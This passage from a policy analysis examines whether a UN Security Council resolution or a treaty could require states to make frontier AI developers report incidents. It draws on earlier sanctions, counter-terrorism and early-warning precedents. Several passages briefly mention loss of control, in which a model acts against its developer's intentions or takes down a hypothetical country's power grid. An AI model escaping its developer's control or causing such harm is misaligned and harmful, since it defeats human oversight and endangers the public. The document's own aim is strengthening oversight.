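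| 2177 (2014), Ebola | The "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak in Africa is a threat to international peace and security | Called on states to send help and lift travel restrictions, but ordered nothing |
| 2532 (2020), COVID-19 | The pandemic is "likely to endanger" international peace and security | Demanded a ceasefire in the conflicts on its agenda, and imposed no public health duties |

The Council could most easily base a finding about AI on misuse by terrorists or criminals. It has already found that terrorism and the spread of biological weapons threaten the peace, so it would only need to add that some AI models could help a small group make such a weapon. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the Council of this in person and asked for international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for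 global safety rules* (2026). A year earlier, Morocco had suggested that the Council consider an approach like resolution 1540 for AI in the hands of non-state groups, as Security Council Report notes.

Resolution 1540 may already cover part of the problem. It requires states to control materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design or make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, if they are listed in a relevant treaty or on the state's own control list. A government that put the weights of a dangerous model on its control list would arguably have to secure them under the resolution, but it would have no duty to ask the developer for test results or to warn anyone.

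A finding limited to misuse would also limit which reports the Council could justify demanding. The Council could justify requiring reports that a model can help with a pathogen or that someone has stolen its weights, but it would struggle to justify requiring a report of the intrusion in Australia, which involved no terrorist.

The Council would need to make a new kind of finding for loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's intentions and nobody can promptly stop it. There may be no hostile person behind the danger. The Ebola resolution offers some precedent, because the Council found a threat to the peace even though nobody was behind the virus. But a finding about loss of control would rest mainly on a forecast, whereas the Ebola epidemic had already killed about 2,500 people, mostly in countries recovering from civil war, and the Council feared it would undo their recovery.

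Relying on a forecast does not in itself prevent the Council from acting. No terrorist group had used a nuclear weapon when the Council adopted resolution 1540, and none has since. There is also more evidence on AI than a few years ago. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show that containment can fail, although the known harm was small. A government that doubts forecasts of catastrophe could fairly reply that these incidents are evidence only of a security problem.

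Some Council members seem reluctant to commit it to anticipating the effects of new technology. In October 2024 the Council adopted a formal statement on how scientific developments affect peace and security, its first on technology as such. According to the organisation Security Council Report, negotiators removed a reference to anticipating these effects and kept only a commitment to take them into account. The organisation also notes that the risks of a new technology may become clear only when it is in wide use, when they may be harder to contain.

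COVID-19 shows that the scale of a disaster does not guarantee a finding, since permanent members who agree that it is terrible can still block one for reasons of their own. By 1 July 2020 the pandemic had killed more than half a million people, around two hundred times as many as Ebola had when the Council acted in 2014. The Council still chose the weaker words "likely to endanger", which come from Chapter VI, where its main powers are to investigate and recommend. Even that took three months, largely because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention the World Health Organization.

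A single serious incident would be the most conventional case. Suppose Calder's model had blacked out half of Sudland, and Sudland suspected that Norland had sent it. The Council could find a threat to the peace and order Norland to hand over what Calder knows. Even without that finding, it could investigate under Article 34, which covers any situation that "might lead to international friction". Governments wary of a general role for the Council tend to accept its role in such cases. Brazil has argued against making the Council a forum for cyber rules, but accepts that it may have to respond to particular cyber incidents with tangible effects on peace.

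An order about one incident would apply only to that incident and would come too late to give a warning. Its greater importance might be political, as a step towards general rules. The Council adopted resolution 1373 seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its response to that one event set permanent rules for every country. An AI disaster could produce a reporting law in the same way, though diplomats working that quickly would probably write a text that suits the recent disaster better than future ones.

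The most practical finding for a designer would combine misuse and loss of control by tying both to dangerous capabilities. The Council could find a threat in the spread of AI systems that can give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or disable critical infrastructure, whether someone misuses them or they escape their developer's control. This would cover the power company in Sudland but leave out most ordinary AI failures, such as a biased hiring tool, which the Council should not regulate.

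### The dispute over general rules

Even a sound finding does not settle whether the Council can respond with permanent rules for all states. In the 1990s the Council set up war crimes tribunals and ran territories. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik, 2005) argues that it did so to restore peace in particular international conflicts. Resolution 1373 was different because its duties were general and had no end date. Costa Rica's representative said at the UN that the Council had, for the first time in history, made law for the rest of the international community. Lawyers now call such a text a legislative resolution.

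Matthew Happold, in *Security Council Resolution 1373 and the Constitution of the United Nations* (2003), argued that the Council had exceeded its powers. On his reading, Chapter VII lets the Council respond to a specific situation or specific conduct. It identifies a threat and acts until that threat ends. Terrorism in general never ends, so a rule against it has no natural end. The wider structure of the Charter also supports him, because states gave the Council the job of keeping the peace and continued to make general law by treaty, which binds only those that consent. Björn Elberling reached a similar conclusion in 2005.

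Another argument for limiting the Council's power comes from Article 26 of the UN Charter, which makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments but requires it to submit them to the members. It would be odd if the Council needed the members' agreement to regulate armaments but could regulate AI developers without it. The usual answer is that Article 26 concerns long-term arms control in ordinary times and does not limit the Council's power to respond to a threat under Chapter VII.

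Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, welcomed the new practice in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002). He thought ordinary treaty-making had become too slow for some dangers, and that the Council could fill the gap if it used the power prudently. Talmon gave a fuller legal defence in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005). Article 39 covers "any" threat to the peace, which can include a general one, and Article 41 leaves the choice of measures to the Council. Under the Charter, the Council must also maintain peace as well as restore it, and maintaining peace is hard if the Council can act only after something has gone wrong.

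In Talmon's view, the Council can legislate only to maintain peace, its rules must be proportionate to the threat, and they should reflect the general will of states, not just the wishes of the Council's members. A duty to report fits the proportionality requirement well because it burdens a developer far less than a licensing system or a ban on training, but a duty to report everything a developer knows about every model would be hard to justify as proportionate.

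Supporters and opponents of legislative resolutions both cite a 1995 decision of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, the tribunal's first defendant, argued that the Council had no power to create the court that was trying him. The appeal judges rejected this because the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, and the Council may take others short of force. But they also held that the law binds the Council, and that its discretion in finding a threat must stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter. They remarked that no international body has formal power to enact laws that directly bind everyone subject to international law. That remark helps opponents less than it seems to, because a reporting resolution would bind states that had accepted the Charter, which would then bind the companies. The decision doesn't settle the dispute, since the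 tribunal dealt with one particular war.

Practice since 2001 favours the Council. In 2014 it ordered all states to criminalise travel abroad for terrorism. In 2017, in resolution 2396, it ordered them to make airlines give national authorities advance passenger data. This is the nearest precedent for AI, because the Council used states to get information from private companies. *Taking stock* (Musmeci, 2023) treats such later resolutions as relevant to how Article 41 should now be read. The argument has some force, because treaties can acquire a settled meaning through how their parties apply them, but the practice of the Council's fifteen members is weaker evidence when other UN members keep objecting.

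Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, takes a middle position, denying that the Council has a general legislative power but regarding resolutions 1373 and 1540 as binding. He observes that the Council has largely avoided legislating in the past decade, having learned from the trouble over resolution 1540. The airline resolution is an exception from that decade, but the Council is unlikely to legislate as readily as it did after 2001.

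Many governments are more concerned about who writes the rules than about the wording of Article 41. At a debate on cyber threats in June 2024, Egypt said that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body" to set norms on matters that require inclusive and transparent processes. Switzerland said at the same debate that the General Assembly and the expert groups it appoints should develop rules of behaviour. Mozambique was willing to give the Council a role in setting norms, but Security Council Report found few other governments that were.

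The same complaint came up in 2004, when the Council was preparing resolution 1540. Germany's ambassador, then president of the Council, said that the draft would move the Council towards making law for all other UN members. India, Egypt, Mexico and others raised concerns, according to Wang. The United Kingdom denied that the Council was legislating and called the draft a cooperative way to strengthen existing treaties. Algeria, then a Council member, said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but voted for the resolution because the danger was urgent and the law had a gap. Switzerland, which was not on the Council, also accepted that the Council could legislate in exceptional circumstances and where the need was urgent.

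Supporters of an AI resolution can reply that under Article 24 the Council acts on behalf of all UN members, and that a treaty may take a decade while frontier models change every few months. They can also point out that the Council negotiated resolution 1540 for months and held an open debate where states outside the Council spoke, whereas it had adopted resolution 1373 in a meeting of a few minutes. For the airline rules, the Council could draw on standards that states had already developed through the UN's civil aviation agency.

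Egypt's objection remains strong. Consultation does not give a country a vote, and two of the states that host the leading AI developers have vetoes. They could write a reporting duty that suits their own companies and impose it on everyone else. The best available answer is to follow the airline model, with a wider group of states working out what AI developers should report and the Council then making a short version compulsory. However, no such standard exists yet for AI, and waiting for one would sacrifice much of the speed that made the Council attractive.

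No court routinely reviews the Council's decisions. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, and another court might consider in passing whether a decision is lawful, as the tribunal did in Tadić's case. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2006), a report from a panel at the Institute for International Law and Justice (IILJ) in New York, suggests that states can refuse to comply if the Council stretches its powers implausibly far. For AI, possible refusal matters more than a lawsuit because a reporting system needs cooperation every day. A government that thinks the order is illegitimate can pass the required law but leave the national authority without staff and send no information.

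Opinio Juris' *Legislator of Last Resort* (2007), a paper on non-proliferation, argues that weapons of mass destruction suit general rules because the field is well defined and close to the Council's work on peace. AI as a whole fails that test because the same model may write poems, design drugs and attack networks. A resolution that limited the disclosure duty to the most capable models and a few kinds of severe danger would come much closer to meeting it, and would therefore have a good claim to be lawful.

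### The text of a resolution

The resolution would open with the finding, in the words of Article 39: the Council "determines" that the spread of AI systems with the dangerous capabilities described above is a threat to international peace and security. It would add that the Council is acting under Chapter VII. The Ebola resolution did not mention Chapter VII, and its requests to states stayed requests. After that opening, five operative paragraphs would be enough. In plain words, they could read:

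1. The Council decides that every state shall, within twelve months, pass and enforce a law requiring any company that trains frontier AI models on its territory to report to a national authority. The company must report serious incidents, theft of model weights, and test results that show one of the dangerous capabilities. *(Order)*
2. The Council decides that a state receiving such a report shall promptly warn any other state that it has reason to believe is in danger. It may leave out technical details that would help an attacker. *(Order)*
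3. The Council decides to set up a committee of its members, with expert staff, to follow how states carry out paragraphs 1 and 2. It calls upon every state to send the committee an account of its new law within six months after that law takes effect. *(The committee is a decision; the account is a request)*
4. The Council calls upon states to exchange reports of near misses and methods of testing, and to help governments that lack the staff to judge a report. *(Request)*
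5. The Council decides that the duties in paragraphs 1 and 2 shall end after three years unless it renews them, and that they do not change anyone's rights or duties under existing disarmament treaties. *(A limit on the orders)*

The difference between "decides" and "calls upon" matters in practice. In 2010 the Council decided that Iran "shall not" carry out activity related to ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons. The resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal replaced this ban with a clause that "called upon" Iran not to work on missiles designed for that purpose. Iran kept testing missiles and argued, among other defences, that nothing legally forbade the tests. Western governments called the tests inconsistent with the resolution but stopped short of calling them illegal.

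Resolution 1373 uses both binding and non-binding language on sharing information. The Council decided that states shall take steps to prevent terrorist acts, including by giving early warning to other states, but only called upon them to find ways of speeding up the exchange of operational information. An AI resolution could similarly require states to warn of danger and ask them to share other information.

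The verb in a resolution does not always settle whether it is binding. In its 1971 opinion, the International Court of Justice also considered the resolution's other terms, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions it relied on. Verbs other than "decides" can bind too. In 1948 the Council "ordered" a ceasefire in Palestine under Article 40, and Wood and Sthoeger's *The UN Security Council and International Law* (2022) gives this as an example of that article's binding effect. The effect of "demands" is more disputed. When the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza in March 2024, the United States abstained and called the resolution non-binding, while China and several other members insisted that it was binding. A drafter who wants Norland to warn Sudland should write "decides" and "shall", and mention Chapter VII, to make it hard for Norland's lawyers to argue that the resolution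 is not binding.

The end date in paragraph 5 would help to meet Happold's objection to permanent rules. It also addresses a practical problem he saw that is not specific to AI, which is that an open-ended order stays in force until the Council repeals it, and any permanent member can veto the repeal. With an end date, however, any permanent member can end the scheme by vetoing its renewal. A member whose leading company had just filed a damaging report would have a strong motive to do so.

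## How states complied when the Security Council ordered them to regulate private conduct

Three of the Council's general orders are old enough to show how governments respond. Resolution 1373 (2001) covers terrorist financing, resolution 1540 (2004) covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and resolution 2396 (2017) covers airline passengers. All three required states to pass laws binding private parties such as banks, exporters and airlines, and an AI resolution would do the same for developers. Almost every state eventually submitted a report under each of the first two, though some took more than twelve years, and it is much harder to find out what changed inside those states.

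### Terrorist finance

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* required states to criminalise terrorist financing, freeze terrorists' funds, and stop anyone on their territory from offering terrorists money or financial services. Private banks hold the accounts, so in practice the order meant new duties for banks.

The Council created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of its fifteen members, to monitor states' compliance. It also called on all states to report within 90 days, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The Council ordered states to pass the laws but only requested the reports, as in the AI resolution sketched earlier.

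Most governments sent the report anyway. Two weeks after the deadline, 117 of the UN's 189 members had done so, according to International Information Programs, a US government news service. The committee's chairman, the British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, said the UN normally considers it a good result when 50% of members submit such a complex report on time. Greenstock told a UN meeting that after nine months the committee had reports from 160 member states and was pursuing the other 29.

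When sixteen states had still not submitted a first report, seven of them had made no written contact at all, according to UN News' *UN Counter-Terrorism Committee key tool in fighting menace, Chairman says*. The seven included Chad, Liberia and Tonga, so a shortage of officials was probably a bigger obstacle than defiance. By April 2003 only São Tomé and Príncipe, Swaziland and Vanuatu had not reported, and they soon did.

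After a state filed its first report, the committee's experts wrote back with questions, and the state answered in a further report. For several years this correspondence was the UN's main way of measuring compliance, and it was a strain on both sides. Early on, the Secretariat was using more than a quarter of its documentation resources to process the reports, according to the record of a UN Security Council meeting. In April 2003, three states had yet to submit a first report and 51 were late with a follow-up, according to UN News' *Security Council calls on UN Member States to submit counter-terrorism reports* (2003). A few years later, governments had yet to submit more than 100 reports to the Council's counter-terrorism committees, according to UN News' *More than 100 reports due to UN anti-terror panels not yet submitted*. Of these, 48 were for a separate committee on Al-Qaida and the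 Taliban, so a small foreign ministry could have several questionnaires to answer at once.

From 2005 the committee relied more on visits, which require the host government's consent. Its permanent staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), had made more than 205 visits to over 119 countries by September 2024, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *What We Do*. More than two decades after the order, roughly seventy countries had still not received a visit. Hungary received its first visit in June 2025, according to the committee's *Hungary makes the Counter-Terrorism Committee's assessment visit report public* (2026).

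Hungary published the result thirteen months later, which few states do. In The Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (2025), Naureen Chowdhury Fink, who used to work at CTED, writes that staff sometimes finish a report long after the visit, if at all, and that private companies can almost never see one. It is also unclear how far governments act on the recommendations. In 2021 the Council asked CTED to review the impact of its own visits, but four years later the review had not been released to the wider UN membership. But Fink credits the visits with getting ministries in the same government to talk to each other and giving the UN a consistent way to compare countries.

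The laws themselves did spread. The resolution called on states to join a 1999 treaty against terrorist financing, which had four parties at the time of the 11 September attacks and now has about 190. The resolution was not the only cause, because the Financial Action Task Force, a body that sets standards against money laundering, pressed for the same laws and can put a state on a public "grey list". But very few treaties have gained parties that fast, and the resolution's contribution is relevant to the choice between a resolution and a treaty for AI because it shows that a resolution can help a treaty gain parties.

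Resolution 1373 also did some damage because it does not define terrorism, so each government could choose its own definition. Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 countries that passed or revised counter-terrorism laws in the decade after the September 11 attacks, and found many broad enough to use against peaceful critics. An Ethiopian court used one in 2012 to sentence the journalist Eskinder Nega to eighteen years in prison. Saudi rules issued in 2014 treated the promotion of atheism as terrorism. These governments might well have punished their critics anyway, but the resolution let them present the laws as a UN requirement.

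The Council later tried to correct this. In 2003 it told states that their measures must respect human rights, and in 2004 it described the kind of acts it meant, but by then every state had reported on its laws.

An AI resolution could go wrong in the same way. If it ordered states to collect "information on risks from AI" without defining the phrase, Norland, the home state in the earlier example, could require Calder to hand over the conversations of users the government dislikes and say it was carrying out a Security Council decision.

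### Weapons of mass destruction

Resolution 1540 is more detailed about domestic law. The text, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires "appropriate effective laws" to keep these weapons from non-state groups. It also requires states to track and guard the relevant materials, police their borders and control exports. As with resolution 1373, the Council set up a committee of all its members and asked states for a first report, this time within six months.

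Mihnea Motoc, the Romanian ambassador who first chaired the committee, recalls that just setting it up took a couple of months. He says states were reluctant because the resolution required things they had never done (interview in *UNSCR 1540 Compass*, 2024, a journal of UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute). States' first reports came in much more slowly than their reports on terrorism.

| Time since the order | First reports under 1373 | First reports under 1540 |
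|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 117 of 189 states (62%) | |
| 9 months | 160 of 189 (85%) | |
| 18 months | 188 of 191 (98%) | |
| 2 years | All | 129 of 191 (68%) |
| 5 years | | More than 160 of 192 (over 83%) |
| 12 years | | 176 of 193 (91%) |
| 18 years | | 185 of 193 (96%) |
| 21 years | | 185 of 193 (96%) |

The same Council made both requests in similar wording, so the wording can't explain the gap. The shock of September 2001 probably explains much of it, along with Greenstock's persistence. Many governments also saw less reason to hurry over weapons that nobody in their country could make. At a Council debate in 2007, South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru argued that reporting was difficult for small states, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Japan and Pakistan thought the committee had reached the limit of the help it could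 give.

Eight states have still never reported to the 1540 Committee. The committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) gives the same number as its 2022 review, and the committee was still writing to those states in September 2025. States that did report have no fixed schedule for updating their reports. Many sent additional information when the committee asked, but others have not updated their reports for years. The committee now encourages voluntary action plans, and 39 states have submitted one.

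The committee's experts built a matrix to compare these very uneven documents. It is a long form with a separate box for each measure the resolution might require. One box, for example, records whether a state has a law against making biological weapons, and another records whether it can punish a breach. The experts fill in the form from the national report and other official sources, and the state can comment.

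The committee's matrices recorded 65 states with laws prohibiting the spread of all three kinds of weapon in 2006, and about 140 in 2011. Pakistan passed an export control act in September 2004, seven months after the physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a nuclear supply network. Some of the increase in the committee's count may come from older laws that the experts had not known about, but a doubling in five years suggests that the resolution had some effect.

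The committee has also carried out three comprehensive reviews. The first, in 2009, reported that more than 160 states had described measures they had taken. The 2016 and 2022 reviews found progress but concluded that full implementation was still a long way off. The 2022 review attributed this partly to shortages of money and technical skill. Controls over biological materials have generally lagged behind those for nuclear and chemical ones. That is a discouraging precedent for AI, since biological materials are in thousands of ordinary laboratories and are much harder to count than uranium.

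The committee's mandate runs until the end of November 2032, under a resolution that the Council adopted unanimously and that requires another comprehensive review before December 2027 (the United Nations' *9204th Meeting (AM)* (2022)). But the committee is short of experts. In March 2026 only six of its nine expert posts were filled, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), which works out at more than thirty countries for each expert.

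The committee also had no chair, because Council members could not agree on how to divide the committee chairs among themselves. They had still not agreed in mid-November, according to allAfrica's *Private Meeting On the African Union Support and Stabilization Mission in Somalia* (2026). The year before, the chair did not start until 29 May, according to the 1540 Committee (2025).

The committee must approve every proposal the remaining experts make, and any single member can block one by objecting. The United States wants to loosen this control, while Russia wants to keep it. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings.

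### What a filed report or a new law proves

Even if Norland reports that it has a law requiring AI developers to disclose dangerous test results, Sudland knows very little about whether it will get a warning. The history of resolution 1540 shows several reasons why.

States reported on their own compliance. Resolution 1540 asked them to describe steps they had taken "or intend to take", so an honest report could consist entirely of plans. The key standard is also vague. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that countries differ in what they consider an "appropriate" law. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider preparing a technical guide, which would have helped clarify this. The committee approved one on export controls in 2025.

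The matrix can't make up for this, because an expert in New York can read a state's statutes but can't see whether its customs officers open containers. The committee notes on each matrix that the matrix is not a tool for measuring compliance, and that a mark in a box does not necessarily mean the state has fully met the obligation.

Malaysia is a good example of the gap between reporting and control. It was at the centre of the case that had alarmed the Council, because a Malaysian engineering company had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, apparently without knowing what they were for. Malaysia reported to the committee early on, but passed a comprehensive law on exports of this kind only in April 2010, days before its prime minister attended an American summit on nuclear security. For about six years, it counted as having reported even though it had no such law.

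The experts could not have pressed Malaysia much harder. Stimson notes that they have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted. The committee formally gives all the resolution's requirements equal weight, so it can't tell a government which of its gaps is the most dangerous. A major exporter can score well despite one serious gap, and a state with no weapons-related industry can score well with little effort.

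Even the state's own contact person may be unable to help. The committee encourages each government to name one, and 157 had done so by March 2026. But a 2020 survey of the contacts for 105 states received only 34 replies, and many of those who replied found reporting difficult and were unclear about their role.

The reports still have some value. Writing one forces officials from several ministries to find out what the others are doing, which Stimson considers an important side benefit. A report that lists no relevant law is also informative, because a government usually can't compel a company to do anything without one. The reports are therefore much better for identifying states that have done nothing than for confirming that the others have succeeded.

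### Airline passenger data

Resolution 2396 is the nearest precedent for AI. The Council adopted it in December 2017, fearing that people who had gone to fight for the Islamic State would return home unnoticed. The resolution covers two kinds of passenger data. Advance passenger information, which the airline collects at check-in, is mostly what is in a passport. A passenger name record is the booking itself, with the route, contact details, payment and baggage.

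The two duties differ slightly. States "shall" require airlines to send the passport data to the national authorities, and they must develop the ability to collect and analyse booking records. The airline sends the file before departure, and a government office compares it with lists of suspects and known patterns of travel.

The Security Council called on states in 2014 to require passport data from airlines, and ordered them to do so in 2017. In 2015, between the two, the UN's counter-terrorism staff counted 51 states that used such data, or 26% of UN members. Worldwide figures since the order are hard to compare because some are counts of laws and others are counts of systems that actually receive data. The UN's Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED) checks compliance when it visits states, but the state visited decides whether to publish the results.

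Compliance is easier to track in the European Union, whose own directive on booking records, adopted before the Council acted, gave governments until May 2018 to pass national laws. That summer, 13 of the 27 states bound by it (48%) had complied by notifying the Commission of their laws. By mid-2020, after Britain had left the EU, 24 of 26 (92%) had fully complied. The Commission had meanwhile opened legal proceedings against the late states, and it took Spain to court. The Security Council can't do that, so the European figures are better treated as an upper limit on how quickly a well-resourced state will act than as a forecast for the rest of the world.

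International standards made the order easier to obey. Airlines, governments and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, had already agreed on a standard message for passenger data, so an airline could send the same kind of file to Canada and to Kenya. ICAO had also made passport-data systems a formal standard two months before the Council's vote, and it later added detailed standards for booking records that applied from 2021.

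The UN also gave governments software for receiving the airlines' data. The Netherlands donated a system that its own authorities had used, and the UN adapted it as goTravel. The UN offered it free, with legal advice and training, through a programme that started in 2019, and dozens of governments have signed up. Such a system is expensive to buy or build, and even a state that has passed the necessary law can't receive the data without one.

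The privacy objections are serious because almost everyone in these files is innocent, and a booking can reveal a person's religion through a meal request or an affair through a shared hotel room. Unlike resolution 1373, this resolution required states from the start to respect human rights, but it did not specify how long they could keep the data or who should supervise them. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, criticised the UN for supplying the software without adequate safeguards, including to governments with poor human rights records.

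Rulings by the EU's highest court suggest where the limits on collecting passenger data might lie. In 2017, a few months before the resolution, the court found that a draft agreement on sending booking records to Canada violated fundamental rights in several respects. In 2022 it upheld the EU's own directive, but only by reading it narrowly. Under that reading, governments may not keep every passenger's data for five years, and may not collect data on all flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat.

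Airlines had faced this kind of conflict before. In the early 2000s, they risked fines or the loss of landing rights if they refused to give the United States their booking data, and risked breaking European privacy law if they agreed. An AI developer required to attach users' conversations to an incident report could face the same problem.

The precedent is weaker than it first appears because an airline needs no judgment to send a passport number, while Calder would have to decide whether a strange test result shows a dangerous capability. It could decide wrongly in good faith.

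The other difference is who benefits. Governments want passenger data for their own use because it shows who is about to land in their country. The Council only called on and encouraged them to share information with other states. An AI resolution would order them to share information about AI risks, so Norland would be collecting embarrassing information about its own company largely for Sudland's benefit. Compliance figures for resolution 2396 cannot show how governments would respond to such an order.

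### How monitoring can end

A permanent member can veto the renewal of a monitoring body that reports on it, as happened with the UN's panel of experts on North Korea. The panel had investigated breaches of UN sanctions on the country since 2009. Its mandate had to be renewed every year, and the Council renewed it for fourteen years. By early 2024 the panel was looking into reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for its war in Ukraine. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April.

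Russia said that it objected to sanctions with no end date. Whatever its motives, it could not repeal these sanctions, because lifting them would take a new resolution, but it could easily remove the people who monitored compliance. The sanctions committee, which consists of Council members, still exists and was amending its list on 13 November 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). The legal obligations have not changed, but the UN no longer has independent investigators to report who is breaking them.

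Other governments and a private research group have filled part of the gap. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight more countries set up their own monitoring team in October 2024, which published its first report the following May. At a Council meeting in spring 2026, the head of the Open Source Centre, a private research group, showed satellite images that appeared to show ships loading banned cargo in North Korea (Ta Nea's *Στο Συμβούλιο Ασφαλείας του ΟΗΕ τα πυρηνικά της Β. Κορέας* (2026)). At the same meeting, the United States asked for the panel's return, while China and Russia wanted looser restrictions.

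These substitutes lack the panel's UN mandate, and all eleven governments are American allies or close partners, so Moscow can easily dismiss their findings. They would also work much less well for AI, because satellites can't photograph a model helping a tester design a pathogen the way they can photograph a ship at a pier.

The veto was possible because the mandate had a limited term. The 1540 committee's mandate runs for ten years at a time, so a hostile member has to wait until 2032 to block its renewal. CTED's mandate used to run for four years. In December 2025 the United States wanted a little over two years, and all fourteen other members preferred four. They settled on just over three, until January 2029, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025). Even on terrorism, where the Council once agreed easily, a statement planned for the 25th anniversary of the September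 11 attacks was to be its first on the subject in five years, and followed reportedly tense talks (Global Issues' *Ambassadors mark 9/11 with counter-terrorism push on AI and drones* (2026)).

An AI committee should have a mandate at least as long as the duties it monitors. If the duties lasted three years but the committee needed renewing every year, a permanent member could keep its formal promise and still end the monitoring by blocking the committee's renewal after an embarrassing report. A long mandate doesn't prevent vacancies in the expert posts or the chair, as the 1540 committee's experience shows. The resolution could help by keeping each chair in office until the Council agrees on a successor, and by letting the Secretary-General fill expert posts if the committee doesn't object within a month.

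### When only a few states host the companies

The 1540 committee measures compliance by counting states, which makes some sense because a terrorist group could look for materials or a safe haven almost anywhere. The same count would be nearly useless for AI. If every UN member except the United States and China passed a reporting law, the compliance rate would be 99%, but the order would miss most of the leading developers. A report from a country where no one trains frontier models, such as Vanuatu, would add nothing.

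Because of this concentration, six experts could follow the handful of host states closely, talk to their national authorities every week and read their laws line by line. The host states are also rich or technically capable, so they could not easily blame the lack of money and skill that delayed so many reports under resolutions 1373 and 1540. If the United States or China failed to comply, it would almost certainly be by choice.

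But concentration also reverses the permanent members' incentives. In 2001 and 2004 they mostly wanted other governments to do what they were already doing. An AI order would fall most heavily on two permanent members and their most valuable companies. Those two could block experts, shorten mandates and veto renewals, and would have a stronger interest in doing so than most permanent members had over terrorist finance. Russia's veto on North Korea suggests that such an interest is enough for a permanent member to obstruct enforcement.

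Public opinion would also put less pressure on AI developers than it put on banks, which could not openly defend a right to serve terrorists. A developer can credibly argue that a reporting duty exposes its trade secrets or helps its foreign rivals, and its government may agree.

If governments followed the airline model for AI, they and the developers would first agree on a standard form to collect the same facts in every country, and test a secure system for sending it. About twenty companies would use the form, so this would be a far smaller job than connecting the world's airlines. A fixed list of questions would also leave less room for abuse than a vague order, because governments couldn't use the form to collect the names of their critics.

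States without developers would still have one job, receiving warnings. If Norland sends an urgent message about a flaw in Sudland's power grid, someone in Sudland has to read it that night and know which engineer to call. Two thirds of the contacts in the 1540 survey did not reply to a questionnaire, which suggests that urgent warnings might also go unanswered. A committee could check this fairly easily by sending each country's contact an unannounced test message twice a year and publishing how long each took to answer.

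## Requiring disclosure by treaty: the record of early-warning conventions

No permanent member of the Security Council can veto a treaty, or end its monitoring by refusing to renew a mandate. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and they can usually leave. Governments have already made two binding agreements mainly for early warning, one on nuclear accidents and one on disease outbreaks. Both require a government to tell others promptly about something embarrassing on its own territory, as an AI treaty would require Norland to do.

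### Four forms of treaty

| Form | Example | Speed | Reach | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone convention | The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents | From months to many years | States that join | High, but hard to update |
| Framework convention with later protocols | The 1985 ozone convention and its 1987 Montreal Protocol | Quick first agreement, with the firm duties coming later | Often wide for the framework, sometimes narrower for the protocols | Low at first, then high |
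| Protocol to an existing treaty | A possible AI reporting protocol to the Council of Europe convention | Saves the time needed to build institutions | Usually only parties to the parent treaty | High |
| Regulations with an opt-out | The International Health Regulations | About two years from adoption to legal force | Every member state that does not object in time | High, but only on subjects agreed in advance |

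Politics affects how quickly governments agree on an instrument at least as much as the instrument's form does. Governments negotiated the 1986 nuclear convention in four months, but Baker points out that they took more than ten years from the first UN discussions to agree on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and oversees the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

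A framework convention lets governments agree on aims and institutions first and negotiate firm duties later. Those negotiations took only two years for ozone. On climate change, the Kyoto Protocol came five years after the 1992 framework and then took more than seven years to enter into force. An AI framework without a protocol would add little to what the Council of Europe convention already contains.

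That convention is the obvious one to which a reporting protocol could be added, but it is not yet in force and China did not help write it. A protocol would probably have the same two problems.

Regulations with an opt-out reach the most states because they bind any government that does nothing. The World Health Organization can adopt such regulations on certain health subjects, and its International Health Regulations have 196 parties. No organisation has a similar power over frontier AI, so states would first have to grant that power by treaty.

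A mixture of amendment procedures would probably suit an AI treaty best. The final clauses of the 2025 Pandemic Agreement (reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025) offer a useful model. An ordinary amendment takes effect only after two thirds of the parties have accepted it, and binds only those that accept. For scientific and technical annexes, the parties can choose a faster procedure, under which an annex binds every party that has not objected within six months. An AI treaty could put the duty to report in its main text and the list of reportable capabilities in an annex of this kind, because the list would be out of date most of the time if every change needed ratification.

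### Why Chernobyl produced a convention in four months

Governments had been discussing nuclear emergencies for two decades before Chernobyl. In the 1960s they abandoned a draft agreement on emergency assistance. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they recognised the benefits of a binding agreement but expected the negotiations to take too long, according to *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006). They instead wrote voluntary guidelines, which they thought might later form the basis for a treaty.

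The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant noticed unexplained contamination on the morning of 28 April, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. The Soviet Union had helped write the guidelines on reporting such accidents. When a journalist asked whether a treaty would have made any difference, Hans Blix, head of the IAEA, answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation" (Los Angeles Times, *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents*, 1986).

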